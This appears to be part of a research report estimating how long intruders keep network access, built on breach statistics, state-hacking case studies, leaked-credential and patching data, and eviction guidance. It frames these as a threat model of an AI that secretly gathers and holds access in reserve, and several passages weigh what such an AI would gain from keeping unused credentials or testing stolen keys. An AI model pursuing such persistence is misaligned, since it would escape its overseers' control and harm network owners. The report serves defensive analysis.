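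A 90-day limit has little effect on the overall median of 14 days, because a stay that investigators record as 90 days instead of 400 is still above the median. The espionage median of 122 days is more sensitive, because the same error moves a case from above it to below it. Mandiant must have had evidence older than 90 days for at least half of the espionage cases, because the median would otherwise have been lower. Shorter limits could also affect the overall median. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours.

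Dwell time may not include the time between the theft of a credential and its first use either. Compromised credentials were the root cause in 42 per cent of the Sophos cases, and investigators did not know how the intruder had obtained them. Some of these thefts may have happened long before the break-in. Investigators have no login to find until the thief uses the password, so dwell time leaves out the period when an AI would be holding access in reserve.

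The selection of clients biases Unit 42's median in both directions, and the net effect is unclear. In every case, the client's security team had asked for outside help, so the data exclude intrusions that a company's own staff stopped within minutes. This makes the median higher than it would be for all detected intrusions. However, organisations that can afford outside investigators may be better at detecting intruders, which would lower the median. In the Sophos data, the large share of monitored customers probably lowers the median compared with that for small companies in general.

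Sophos also excluded cases that its investigators could not clarify sufficiently. Long intrusions with missing logs were probably overrepresented among these cases, and if so, excluding them also lowered the median.

### What dwell time implies about access lifetime

An intruder can keep access after being detected. In one Sophos case, an intruder used fake login pages to steal passwords and session tokens from a company's employees. The company was slow to reset the passwords, and a stolen token kept working because tokens for that service last 90 days by default. Nearly a week after the first thefts, the intruder sent another round of fake messages from an employee's real account.

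If an intruder still has access on the day of detection, as in most discoveries of an intrusion in progress, the access lasted at least as long as the dwell time. If the intruder has already left, the dwell time can be longer than the access lasted. Sophos investigators often see thieves enter quietly, copy data and leave without contacting the victim. Dwell time measured from the break-in to the discovery of such a theft would include days when nobody was using the access, and perhaps days when it no longer worked.

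If routine maintenance ends an intruder's access early, the intrusion may never be investigated. Intruders who keep their access longer have more time to be caught. Investigators' cases may therefore overrepresent durable footholds. The median dwell time would then overestimate how long an average foothold lasts, even though it underestimates how long intrusions go undetected.

Dwell time also measures how long an intruder stays anywhere in a network, and the intruder may rely on several footholds over that time. Suppose an intruder starts with three footholds, each with a half-life of 54 days, and loses them independently. The chance that at least one still works after 122 days is about 50 per cent. A median stay of 122 days is therefore possible even if each foothold's half-life is less than half as long. Each of these footholds would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a year,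 compared with 13 per cent for a foothold with a half-life of 122 days. Intruders who replace the footholds they lose can stay just as long with footholds that have even shorter half-lives.

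## Case reports of state intruders who stayed for months or years

Governments and security companies have described some intrusions in enough detail to show when access began, what the intruder wanted it for, how defenders found it and whether the intruder came back. Many of the recent reports concern groups that US agencies or Google link to China. US agencies believe one of these groups was saving its access for a future conflict, so it closely resembles an AI that collects access and waits.

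### Volt Typhoon and the Littleton utility

Volt Typhoon is the usual name for a Chinese state group that broke into American infrastructure networks. The main public account is *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in February 2024 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies. The US agencies had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had seen signs that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

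The group typically got in through flaws in firewalls and other internet-facing equipment. After that it relied mainly on stolen passwords to genuine accounts and rarely used malware. Patching those flaws later would not shut out an intruder who already had a working password, and a malware scan might find nothing.

The US agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems, such as power and water controls, in case of a major crisis or conflict. They inferred this because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage and because, once it had working accounts, it did little except study the network. At one victim it reached a control system and was in a position to reach a second. China denies hacking American infrastructure, according to CBS News. The agencies' evidence is about preparation for an attack, so it doesn't show whether the access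 would have been good enough to carry one out.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, saving access for a crisis is the best choice when a few rare events matter far more than the rest. Volt Typhoon went back to the same organisations over several years to check its access and steal fresh credentials, so a stay of five years does not mean that one stolen password worked for five years. At one victim it probably copied the database of user accounts from three central login servers over a four-year period, and at another it copied the database twice in nine months. An old copy gradually becomes less useful as people change their passwords and leave their jobs.

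Each of these visits gave defenders another chance to notice the group. If each visit carried a 5 per cent risk of discovery (an illustrative figure), an intruder who returned twice a year for five years would have about a 40 per cent chance of being caught. An AI that held access in reserve would likewise have to choose between letting its credentials go stale and risking exposure to renew them.

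The electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, is the victim with the most detailed public timeline. It serves two small towns and generates no power. On a Friday in November 2023, Nick Lawler of the utility got a call from a man who said he was from the FBI. According to the American Public Power Association, the caller told him that the utility was one of about 200 infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had broken into. Lawler thought the call was a scam until federal agents came to his office the following Monday.

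The intruders had been inside since February 2023, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025), a notice from an organisation that shares security information among water utilities. The call came between 262 and 289 days after access began. Officials from the Department of Homeland Security then wanted to keep watching the intruders to learn their methods, which left the network exposed for about another month. Dwell time measured to the call was about nine months, and total access lasted about ten. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* and SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* give figures closer to the total.

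Dragos (2025), a security company whose sensors the utility had been installing, traced the intruders' movements to machines close to the control systems. It found that they had collected data about those systems but no sensitive customer data. The data would help a saboteur, but a spy might want it too, so its collection doesn't establish the group's purpose. Dragos' case study, which also advertises its products, doesn't date the intrusion, so the February start date comes from secondary accounts.

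The utility ended the intruders' access by rebuilding its network from scratch, with key parts isolated from each other. A year later, Lawler reported no harm to the utility or its customers, and none of these accounts mentions the intruders returning.

The group had also taken over hundreds of small office and home routers in the United States to hide where its connections came from. In December 2023 the FBI ended its access to hundreds of them in a single operation, removing the malware under a court order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That access was fragile anyway, because the malware did not survive a router being switched off. The network company Lumen saw a sharp rise that month in attempts to break into routers again, according to Defense One (2024). Losing the routers made it harder for the group to hide, but it did not cancel the passwords the group had stolen from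 utilities.

In October 2025, nearly two years after the call to Littleton, the White House told CBS News that it was still working to "assess exposure and mitigate the damage".

### Salt Typhoon in telecoms networks

In an advisory issued on 27 August, CISA (2025) and its partners described ongoing attempts by Chinese state groups to gain long-term access to infrastructure networks around the world. The groups, which overlap with the group that security companies call Salt Typhoon, had targeted telecommunications, transport, hotel and military networks. The agencies believed that the stolen information fed a global espionage system, so this access was in use and not held in reserve.

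According to HSToday, the advisory drew on investigations that continued until July 2025. HSToday also lists five names that companies use for overlapping activity. If several groups, or several parts of one group, are in the same network, removing the known intruder doesn't show that the network is clean.

The size of a telecoms network makes this harder. Suppose an intruder has access to 50 routers and a check recognises a compromised router 95 per cent of the time. The chance of finding all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, and on average the check misses two or three. The company may believe it has removed the intruder, and if suspicious activity starts again, investigators may be unable to tell whether the intruder came back or never left. Sending logs to a central system, as the agencies advise, would help them tell, because an intruder who controls a router can't easily alter records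 stored elsewhere.

### BRICKSTORM on unmonitored equipment

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that Chinese groups have installed mainly on network appliances and on servers that manage virtual machines. An appliance is a device, such as a firewall, that usually runs only its maker's software and can't run the monitoring programs that companies put on laptops and ordinary servers. The average of 393 days in Mandiant's statistics comes from BRICKSTORM cases. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes investigations since March 2025 at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies in the United States.

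Like Salt Typhoon, the intruders used their access while they had it, reading the email of selected people and copying source code. Yoder and colleagues think that the stolen material may help the intruders find new zero-days, and that access to service providers may let them reach the providers' customers.

If defenders had discovered these intrusions at a constant rate, an average of 393 days would correspond to a median of 272 days, more than twice the 122-day median for Mandiant's espionage cases. The average is uncertain because the logs from the first days no longer existed in many cases.

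The intruders usually worked through one copy of the backdoor and kept at least two other compromised appliances as backups. As in the earlier example with three footholds, an intruder can stay much longer than the average foothold lasts. If losses are independent and the intruder replaces nothing, an average stay of 393 days requires each foothold to last only 214 days on average.

Mandiant also did not see BRICKSTORM's operators reuse internet addresses or copies of the malware across victims, so evidence from one investigation did not directly identify other victims. After one organisation began investigating, the intruders installed a copy that would not contact them until a date months later, so a few weeks without detected activity after a clean-up are weak evidence that an intruder has gone.

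CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) describes an intrusion at one organisation that lasted at least 510 days. On 11 April 2024 the intruders used a hidden control program on one of the organisation's web servers. By the next day they had reached the internal network and stolen the credentials of an outside company that managed some of its systems. They used these credentials to reach the server where they installed BRICKSTORM, and they also copied cryptographic keys from a server that handled logins. The backdoor gave them access until at least 3 September 2025. The intrusion could have begun before 11 April 2024, because CISA couldn't tell when the control program was installed.

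Nextgov's *China is using advanced ‘Brickstorm’ malware against government and IT orgs* (2025) compares this with a breach at the network equipment maker F5, where hackers had reportedly had access since 2023.

Some intruders kept their access after they stopped using BRICKSTORM. *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related group that had exploited a flaw in a Dell backup product since at least mid-2024. In September 2025 the group replaced copies of BRICKSTORM with a newer backdoor, GRIMBOLT. Google had published its report on BRICKSTORM that month, but Ukhanov and colleagues could not tell whether the group was reacting to investigators or had planned the change. A defender who searched only for BRICKSTORM after that could have missed a foothold more than a year old.

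The security company Volexity investigated an organisation that a BRICKSTORM group had entered at least 18 months earlier. The Hacker News (2026) reported that after the organisation had cleaned its network, the intruders logged in to its firewall with stolen administrator credentials that still worked, and spread from there again. Daily Security Review's *VerdantBamboo PLENET Backdoor Sustained 18-Month M365 Intrusion*, a less authoritative account, says they were back within days. Investigators then discovered that the group had also compromised the company that managed the organisation's systems, and that cleaning the organisation's own machines had not removed this access.

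### Storm-0558 and a key from 2016

Storm-0558, another Chinese espionage group, got into government email with a stolen signing key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, its business email service also accepted tokens signed with this key. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the finding of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, that the key and the flaw together gave the group full access to almost any account on that service.

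The group began reading mail in May 2023, according to Duo, a security company. The US State Department noticed on 15 June and told Microsoft, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. SC Media reports that the group had reached more than 500 mailboxes at 22 organisations by then. Microsoft ended the known method of access by changing its own services. The group's access to all the mailboxes depended on one key, so it could lose access to every organisation at once.

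The dwell time was two to six weeks, measured from the first access to mail. The group may have stolen the key much earlier. Duo puts the possible start of the operation in 2021, when the group compromised a device connected with Microsoft. If the group stole the key then, it held the key for 16 to 28 months before the email intrusions began.

However, nobody has established when or how the group stole the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said the key most probably came from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft corrected this account in March 2024, after the Review Board had questioned it, and still has not determined where the group got the key, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*.

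Microsoft also doesn't know when the group discovered that the key worked for business accounts. If it found out after stealing the key, the key became far more valuable without another break-in. This is a reason for an AI to keep credentials that have no immediate use, provided they stay valid.

TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack* reports that this key, from 2016, was still active in 2023 because Microsoft had stopped replacing its signing keys on schedule. If Microsoft had replaced them yearly, a key stolen in 2021 would have expired within a year, before May 2023, even if Microsoft never learned of the theft.

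### What kept the intruders in

The first of several causes that the long stays share is unmonitored equipment. Yoder and colleagues found that companies often leave appliances out of their inventories, monitoring and central logs. An intruder on such a device faces little risk of detection there, but can still lose access when the owner replaces or updates it. The lack of monitoring therefore lowers only the part of the loss rate λ that comes from detection.

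Genuine accounts helped the intruders in almost every case. Volt Typhoon logged in as administrators, BRICKSTORM's operators used stolen passwords to move between machines, and Storm-0558 produced tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted. Littleton had not regularly changed the passwords for key systems, and an administrator's credentials gave access to its entire network.

Stolen accounts alone cannot explain a long stay, because they were also a common cause of the intrusions that Sophos studied, most of which were short. Volt Typhoon had the same kind of access but, unlike those intruders, did very little with it.

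Low activity may therefore help an intruder stay longer than the method of entry does. But an intruder can also be active for a long time if it works from machines that produce few records. BRICKSTORM's operators, for example, stole email and source code and still stayed for over a year on average.

Short log retention makes a later search much harder, though it doesn't itself prevent an alarm. If the records of the first months are gone, investigators may not learn which accounts the intruder used or where it installed a second backdoor. They may then leave one of these in place, and the intruder can use it to return.

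Good logs can shorten a stay considerably. The State Department found Storm-0558 within weeks through enhanced records of who had opened which mailbox, according to BTW Media. This comparison involves one case and a different kind of service, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to logging.

All of these explanations also come from intrusions that lasted long enough to become notable. To test them, researchers would need to compare these with short intrusions by the same groups, including those that ended when a company happened to replace a firewall, but short intrusions rarely lead to a public report. Each explanation is plausible because it has a clear mechanism, but the case reports can't show how much each one lengthens an intrusion.

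### Why the known cases can mislead

Access typically lasts for less time than it did in the famous cases, because longer intrusions are more likely to become famous. Volt Typhoon kept access to some of its victims for at least five years, but the agencies did not publish how long it stayed at the others. Littleton was the only utility willing to discuss Chinese hacking with CBS News, although the FBI had counted about 200 victims.

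The longest known stay is weak evidence of how long a typical one lasts. Suppose 200 footholds began five years ago and each has the same constant loss rate. If their half-life is about 223 days, there is an even chance that at least one still works today. With 40 footholds, the half-life would have to be about 311 days to give the same chance. A few five-year stays are therefore compatible with most footholds failing within a year.

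The bias grows when investigators search many networks at about the same time, because they find only the intrusions still in progress, and long ones are more likely to be in progress on any given day. In the earlier mixture, half of all new footholds have a half-life of 14 days and half have one of 122 days. If new footholds appear at a steady rate, about 90 per cent of those working on any given day are the durable kind. All the footholds working that day would be 160 days old on average, although the average foothold lasts only 98 days in total.

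Most of the recorded lengths are minimums, however, which biases the record the other way.

| Case | Length on record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon's longest stays | At least five years | The full length, and how many victims they involve |
| Littleton | About ten months | The exact day in February when access began |
| Salt Typhoon | Still in progress in August 2025 | When access ended, if it has |
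| BRICKSTORM victim in CISA's report | At least 510 days | How and when the intruders first got in |
| BRICKSTORM victim in Volexity's investigation | At least 18 months, followed by a return | The full length of the first stay |
| Storm-0558's access to mailboxes | Two to six weeks | The exact day in May when it began |
| Storm-0558's hold on the signing key | Unknown, possibly since 2021 | When and how the group stole it |

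Treating a minimum stay as a complete one can seriously underestimate how long footholds last. Suppose researchers follow ten footholds for an average of 400 days each, and only five fail in that time. If the loss rate is constant, the best estimate of the average lifetime is the total time observed divided by the number of losses. That is 4,000/5, or 800 days, twice the average observed stay.

Case reports omit undiscovered intrusions, some of which are probably long. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that when Google published its BRICKSTORM findings in September 2025, it expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years. In several cases the intruders had already removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. A victim without such backups might never learn of the intrusion or how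 long it lasted.

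## Measured lifetimes of leaked credentials and unpatched systems

Many of the long intrusions in the case reports depended on passwords that nobody changed or equipment that nobody monitored. Researchers can measure some of this neglect without waiting for anyone to discover an intrusion, by testing whether leaked keys still work or scanning machines to see whether their owners have installed a fix. These studies cover far more cases than breach investigations do. But most of the keys and machines in them probably had no intruder, so the results show how long access would have been available, not how long anyone kept it.

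### Leaked secrets that still work

Programmers sometimes leave passwords, API keys and other credentials in code they publish. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding these leaks, scans new public code on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the company found 28.65 million new credentials there in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before.

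GitGuardian also retests secrets from old leaks to see whether they still work. Of those it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025 and over 64 per cent in January 2026. By then the leaks were between three and four years old, so the median lifetime of these secrets is more than three years.

GitGuardian found that 66 per cent of the working secrets leaked in 2023 were still valid, as were 70 per cent of those from 2024 and 77 per cent of those from 2025. If leaks were spread evenly through the year, the 2025 secrets had been exposed for about six months on average, and 23 per cent had already stopped working. If the 2022 secrets had kept failing at that rate, only about 16 per cent would have lasted until 2026. Apparently, most owners who respond to a leak do so within months, and owners who haven't responded by then usually leave the secret valid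 for years.

A fall from 70 to 64 per cent in a year is a loss of about 9 per cent, or a half-life of seven or eight years. Most owners who were going to respond to a 2022 leak had presumably done so by 2025. The 9 per cent may therefore be close to the rate at which neglected secrets stop working for routine reasons, such as a closed account.

These figures probably overstate how long a typical stolen key would be useful. Some secrets survive because their owners have abandoned the project, and GitGuardian's risk model rates about 10 per cent of valid secrets as low-impact because they give access only to test systems or trivial data. GitHub blocks many common credentials before they become public, so the sample overrepresents keys from newer services that lack this protection. GitGuardian gives no sample size for the retest, and it can't automatically check many passwords and private keys.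 It also has a commercial interest in reporting high survival rates.

The *2025 DBIR Executive Summary* (2025), from the American telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reports a much shorter time, a median of 94 days to remediate secrets found in GitHub repositories. This is compatible with GitGuardian's result if Verizon's figure covers only secrets that owners eventually dealt with. For example, if owners revoke 36 of every 100 leaked secrets, half of those within 94 days, the median time to remediation is 94 days even though the other 64 secrets still work years later.

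Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) shows that companies' suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in their cloud systems. They fixed half of the accounts that lacked proper multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, within a month, but only 23 per cent of suppliers fixed all of theirs. These figures cover weak passwords rather than stolen ones, but an intruder who guesses a weak password can use it until somebody changes it.

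GitGuardian and Google also studied a million leaked private keys, the secret halves of key pairs used for encryption and signatures. About 45,000 matched trusted certificates, the documents used to prove a website's identity, and half had a valid certificate when they leaked. Certificates expire, and by September 2025 only 2,600 were still valid. The researchers sent more than 4,000 warnings to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10 per cent responded. They then contacted the authorities that issue certificates, which revoked all the remaining ones.

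A thief with many of these keys would have lost them together, because a small number of issuers could cancel them all, even though most owners did not reply to the warnings. An AI that had collected keys from many customers of one cloud provider would face the same risk, since the provider could cancel them all without waiting for its customers. But the provider might hesitate, because cancelling a key also stops the customer's own programs that rely on it.

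### Why some credentials last hours and others years

Many session tokens last only minutes or hours because the system that issues them can replace them automatically without the user noticing. But the lifetime is a setting, and some services use a long one, such as the 90 days in the Sophos case. An intruder who still controls the user's computer may also be able to copy each new token as it arrives. The intruder then keeps access for as long as that control lasts, however short the tokens' lifetimes are.

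A key that one program uses to reach another is harder to replace. GitGuardian explains that such keys end up in build systems, packaged software and settings that several teams and suppliers share. Somebody has to find and update every copy, or the programs that use the old key stop working. Many teams therefore leave the old key in place. Among GitGuardian's customers, secrets kept well past their replacement date made up 60 per cent of the policy breaches that its software flagged. In an extreme example, Microsoft's signing key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

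GitGuardian recommends that each program prove its identity when it needs access and receive a credential that soon expires. If this works, a stolen credential is useful only briefly, even if nobody discovers the theft.

Credentials stored closer to a running service are also more likely to work. GitGuardian examined code stores and software registries that companies had accidentally left open to the internet, and found about 80,000 secrets, of which 10,000 worked. Among credentials for code-hosting services, 40 per cent of those from packaged software worked, compared with only 2 per cent of those from the code stores. For cloud credentials, the shares were 60 and 47 per cent. Packaged software is closer to what a company runs, so the company is more likely to still need the keys in it.

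In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malware hidden in software packages collected 33,185 different credentials from 6,943 machines, 59 per cent of which were automated build machines. At least 3,760 of the credentials (about 11 per cent) still worked when GitGuardian analysed them. Each working credential appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine. Revoking a credential would have made every copy useless, whereas deleting some of the copies would have left the thief with a working one.

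This 11 per cent is a share of everything the malware collected, including secrets that had already expired and others that GitGuardian could not test. The 64 per cent in the study of old leaks is a share of secrets known to have worked at the start. If an AI copied every credential it came across, most of them probably wouldn't work, but the few that did might keep working for years.

### Public leaks and quiet thefts

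The owner of a publicly leaked key can learn of the leak in several ways. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million warning emails to programmers in 2025. Other thieves may also find the key and use it carelessly, which can alert the owner or the company that issued it. If only one intruder has the key and rarely uses it, the owner has no reason to revoke it. The key will then stop working only for routine reasons, such as scheduled rotation or a closed account.

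A quietly stolen key should therefore last longer than an identical one that leaked in public. However, the keys in leak studies may differ from those an AI would most want, and people who publish keys by mistake may be less likely to replace them regularly. A well-run company may replace its important keys automatically, which could end an intruder's access within days even if the company never learned of the theft. A loss rate of 9 per cent a year is plausible for neglected keys but far too low for well-managed ones.

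An AI that regularly tested its stolen keys would risk discovery, as Volt Typhoon did with its repeated visits, but without testing it would not know which keys still worked. After a year, about 91 per cent of untested keys would still work if their half-life were seven years, but only about 7 per cent if it were 94 days.

### Flaws that nobody has reported

Software flaws can also stay available for years, at least while the public doesn't know about them. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) found an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, measured from a flaw's private discovery to its public disclosure. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the sample contained more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, and 40 per cent were still unknown to the public. The median time needed to write a working exploit was 22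 days.

RAND's researchers couldn't find what distinguished exploits that failed early from those that lasted many years. The Intercept reported that severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones, and that flaws in widely available programs were not fixed sooner either. Someone who held several exploits would therefore have had little basis for choosing which to keep for later.

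Some people in the trade thought RAND's average of 6.9 years was far too long. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that had supplied a zero-day to a law enforcement customer, put the average shelf life at about one year and the maximum at three. He said patching and public disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years. If exploits fail at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years gives an 87 per cent chance of lasting one more year, while an average of one year gives 37 per cent. Brown was speaking from experience and gave no dataset, but RAND's sample went back to 2002 and may have reflected a period when patching and disclosure were less common.

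Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, warned that RAND's rediscovery rate, about 5.7 per cent a year, changes considerably with the length of time examined. They also thought it too simple to call a zero-day either alive or dead. For example, an upgrade may remove a flaw from the current version of a program while older copies still in use remain open to attack.

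Rediscoveries can also come close together. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for three years. A Google researcher and a Finnish security company then found it independently within a few days of each other. A constant yearly rate does not capture this clustering, which could become more common if many researchers search the same code with the same AI model.

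### From disclosure to patch

A flaw usually becomes public with a fix or shortly before one, and its usefulness to an intruder then depends on how quickly owners act. The main data concern CISA's catalogue of flaws that intruders are known to have exploited. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found a median of five days between a flaw's publication and its addition to the catalogue, based on 292 flaws. CISA lists a flaw only after exploitation has begun, so five days is an upper limit on the typical time to exploitation.

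For 17 flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, the median time between publication and CISA listing the flaw as exploited was zero days. CISA listed nine of them on or before the day of publication, so even a company that patched these nine on the first day might have been too late.

Most owners take much longer than a day. In the 2026 edition of its report, Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. This median must cover only the flaws that were completely fixed, because a median across all of them would mean that half were fixed within 43 days.

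The slowdown may be smaller than it seems. Verizon's 2025 edition gave a median of 38 days for the whole catalogue and 32 days for edge devices alone. If 38 days is the right comparison, the median rose by five days, not eleven. Edge devices did better than average in that edition. Tenable, a security company that supplied some of the data, reports in its *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) that organisations completely fixed 54 per cent of the edge-device flaws and left 30 per cent entirely unfixed.

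*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that contributed more than a billion patching records to Verizon over four editions of the DBIR. Qualys's records count each flaw on each machine separately, whereas Verizon's 43 days appear to measure how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on every affected machine. One forgotten server can delay the complete fix by months, even if all the others were patched within a week.

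The same difference helps explain why so few fixes are complete. In the Qualys data for 2025, about 9 per cent of cases had no near-term prospect of a fix. If each machine independently has a 91 per cent chance of getting the patch, only 27 per cent of organisations with 14 affected machines will patch them all. An intruder who could use any of the 14 would still have a way into the other 73 per cent.

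The rate of patching also changes over time. runZero's *Beyond bugs* quotes Verizon's estimate that organisations at their best fix 30 to 40 per cent of cases in the first week. If they fixed the same share of the remaining cases each week, between 13 and 24 per cent would still be open after four weeks. Abbasi reports that 35 per cent were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 per cent in 2024. Machines that are easy to patch get fixed early, so those left are increasingly ones that nobody looks after.

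Abbasi argues that the work has outgrown what people can do. The number of cases in the Qualys data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, while the median time to close one stayed the same. Part of that growth could come from Qualys monitoring more machines, and Qualys sells the automatic patching it proposes as a solution. But Verizon's figures also suggest a limit on capacity. According to TechTarget, the median organisation had 16 of the catalogue's flaws to fix in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024. Multiplying each number by the share of flaws completely fixed that year gives about four fixed flaws in both years.

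### AI-driven discovery of flaws

Verizon's data end in November 2025, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model disrupted the industry, as Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes. By then, 31 per cent of breaches already began with an exploited flaw, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, the researchers attributed the increase more to organisations falling behind with patches than to AI, although they expected new models to make the problem worse.

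AI could shorten the life of secret flaws by making it more likely that somebody else finds them. If rediscovery became ten times as frequent as in RAND's study, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within a year would rise from 5.7 to about 44 per cent. A collection of unused exploits would then lose much of its value within a year or two.

Faster discovery could have the opposite effect on public flaws, because each new one adds to a queue that organisations already can't clear. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes a related backlog among the people who receive reports of flaws. The volume of reports led cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, to close its reporting programme and HackerOne to close a reward scheme. If discovery speeds up and patching does not, intruders would have more known flaws to choose from, even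 as secret ones became less dependable. Automatic patching could change this, but nothing in the 2025 data shows it happening at scale.

### What a patch leaves behind

Patching a flaw stops intruders from using it again, but those already inside may no longer need it. If intruders begin exploiting a flaw on day 5 and the owner finishes patching on day 43, the intruders have 38 days to steal passwords or create accounts that the patch won't disable.

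The BADCANDY backdoor shows how patches, restarts and account checks each end a different part of an intruder's access. Intruders have been installing it on Cisco network devices since October 2023 through a flaw in the devices' web interface, according to *Don't take BADCANDY from strangers* (2025) by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency. Restarting a device removes the backdoor, but an intruder can reinstall it unless the owner also installs the patch. Even then, the intruder may still have access through accounts they created or credentials they took, so ASD also tells owners to look for unfamiliar accounts and settings.

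| Date | Devices in Australia |
|---|---|
| Late October or November 2023 | Over 400 compromised |
| During 2025 | Under 200 compromised |
| July to late October 2025 | Over 400 potentially compromised at some point |
| Late October 2025 | Over 150 still compromised |

Cisco's patch had been available for more than two years by then, according to iTnews' *Scores of Australian Cisco devices remain BADCANDY infected*. ASD had sent owners several rounds of warnings, but it saw signs that intruders were returning to devices whose owners it had already warned. It believes the intruders can tell when a backdoor disappears and then break in again.

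The total number of compromised devices fell from 400 to 150 in two years, a half-life of about 17 months. New infections kept replacing those that owners removed, so a typical infection did not necessarily last that long.

The 2025 counts allow a rough estimate of how long a single infection lasted. If 180 devices were infected on 1 July, 150 were infected on 24 October, and 400 different devices were infected at some point in those 115 days, then 220 were newly infected and 250 were cleaned. With about 165 infected on an average day, the average infection lasted 165 × 115 / 250, or about 76 days. The real figure would be lower if intruders returned repeatedly to the same devices, since each device counts only once. It would be higher if some of the 400 suspected cases were not infections.

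The intruders thus kept access to this group of devices much longer than to any one of them. In the steady-stock formula, r/λ, restarts raise the loss rate, λ, but the rate of new footholds, r, stays high until patching lowers it.

The same problem arose with software registries that companies had left open to the internet. About 18 per cent of them had become inaccessible within weeks of GitGuardian's scan, but credentials from several of these still worked afterwards. Closing a registry stopped new visitors from copying its credentials, but did not stop anyone who already had a copy from using it.

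### Lifetimes by type of asset

Some of the figures below measure how long access lasted, and others measure how long owners took to fix weaknesses that intruders may never have used.

| Asset | Typical measured lifetime | Source | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session token | Often minutes or hours, but 90 days in one case | Issuers' settings; Sophos for the 90 days | An intruder on the user's computer may get replacements |
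| Working secret leaked in public code | Median over three years | GitGuardian | Includes abandoned projects; the company sells leak detection |
| Leaked secret that the owner dealt with | Median 94 days | Verizon | Probably omits secrets that still work |
| Weak password or badly set permission at a supplier | Half remain after almost eight months | Verizon | Measures weaknesses, not intrusions |
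| Flaw known only to its finder | Average 6.9 years | RAND | One private collection, 2002 to 2016 |
| Known exploited flaw on one machine | Median nine days, but about 9 per cent have no fix in prospect | Abbasi | Covers machines that Qualys monitors |
| Known exploited flaw across an organisation | Median 43 days for a complete fix; 74 per cent not completely fixed | Verizon | The median covers only completed fixes |
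| BADCANDY on a Cisco device | Roughly two and a half months | Estimate from ASD's counts | Repeat infections of one device count once |

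## How responders remove an intruder, and how removal fails

After defenders detect an intruder, how long it keeps access depends on how quickly and completely they remove it. In the invented example that began on 3 March, the footholds lasted four weeks after detection, and a key that investigators overlooked lasted another eleven weeks. Patching the flaw that let the intruder in may not be enough, because backdoors and stolen passwords can keep working afterward.

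CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* distinguishes eradication from eviction, terms that security teams often use interchangeably. Eradication removes malware and other technical traces, while eviction is a coordinated effort to remove the intruder and prevent a return. An intruder with an administrator's password can survive eradication, because a malware scan won't find a stolen password.

### The work in order

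CISA's May 2021 *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* sets out the whole process of removing an intruder for one campaign. Russia's foreign intelligence service had put malicious code into Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and used that code to enter the networks of US agencies and companies. CISA wrote the guidance for federal agencies where the intruders had been active after getting in, and told them to complete every step in order.

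Responders first establish the extent of the intrusion. CISA told agencies to list every credential stored or used on the Orion server and trace which systems each one had been used to access. An agency that could not confirm that all this activity was innocent had to assume the intruders held the most powerful credentials on the server. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises responders to look beyond the machines already known to be affected. If they skip this or do it superficially, the intrusion may continue elsewhere indefinitely without their knowledge.

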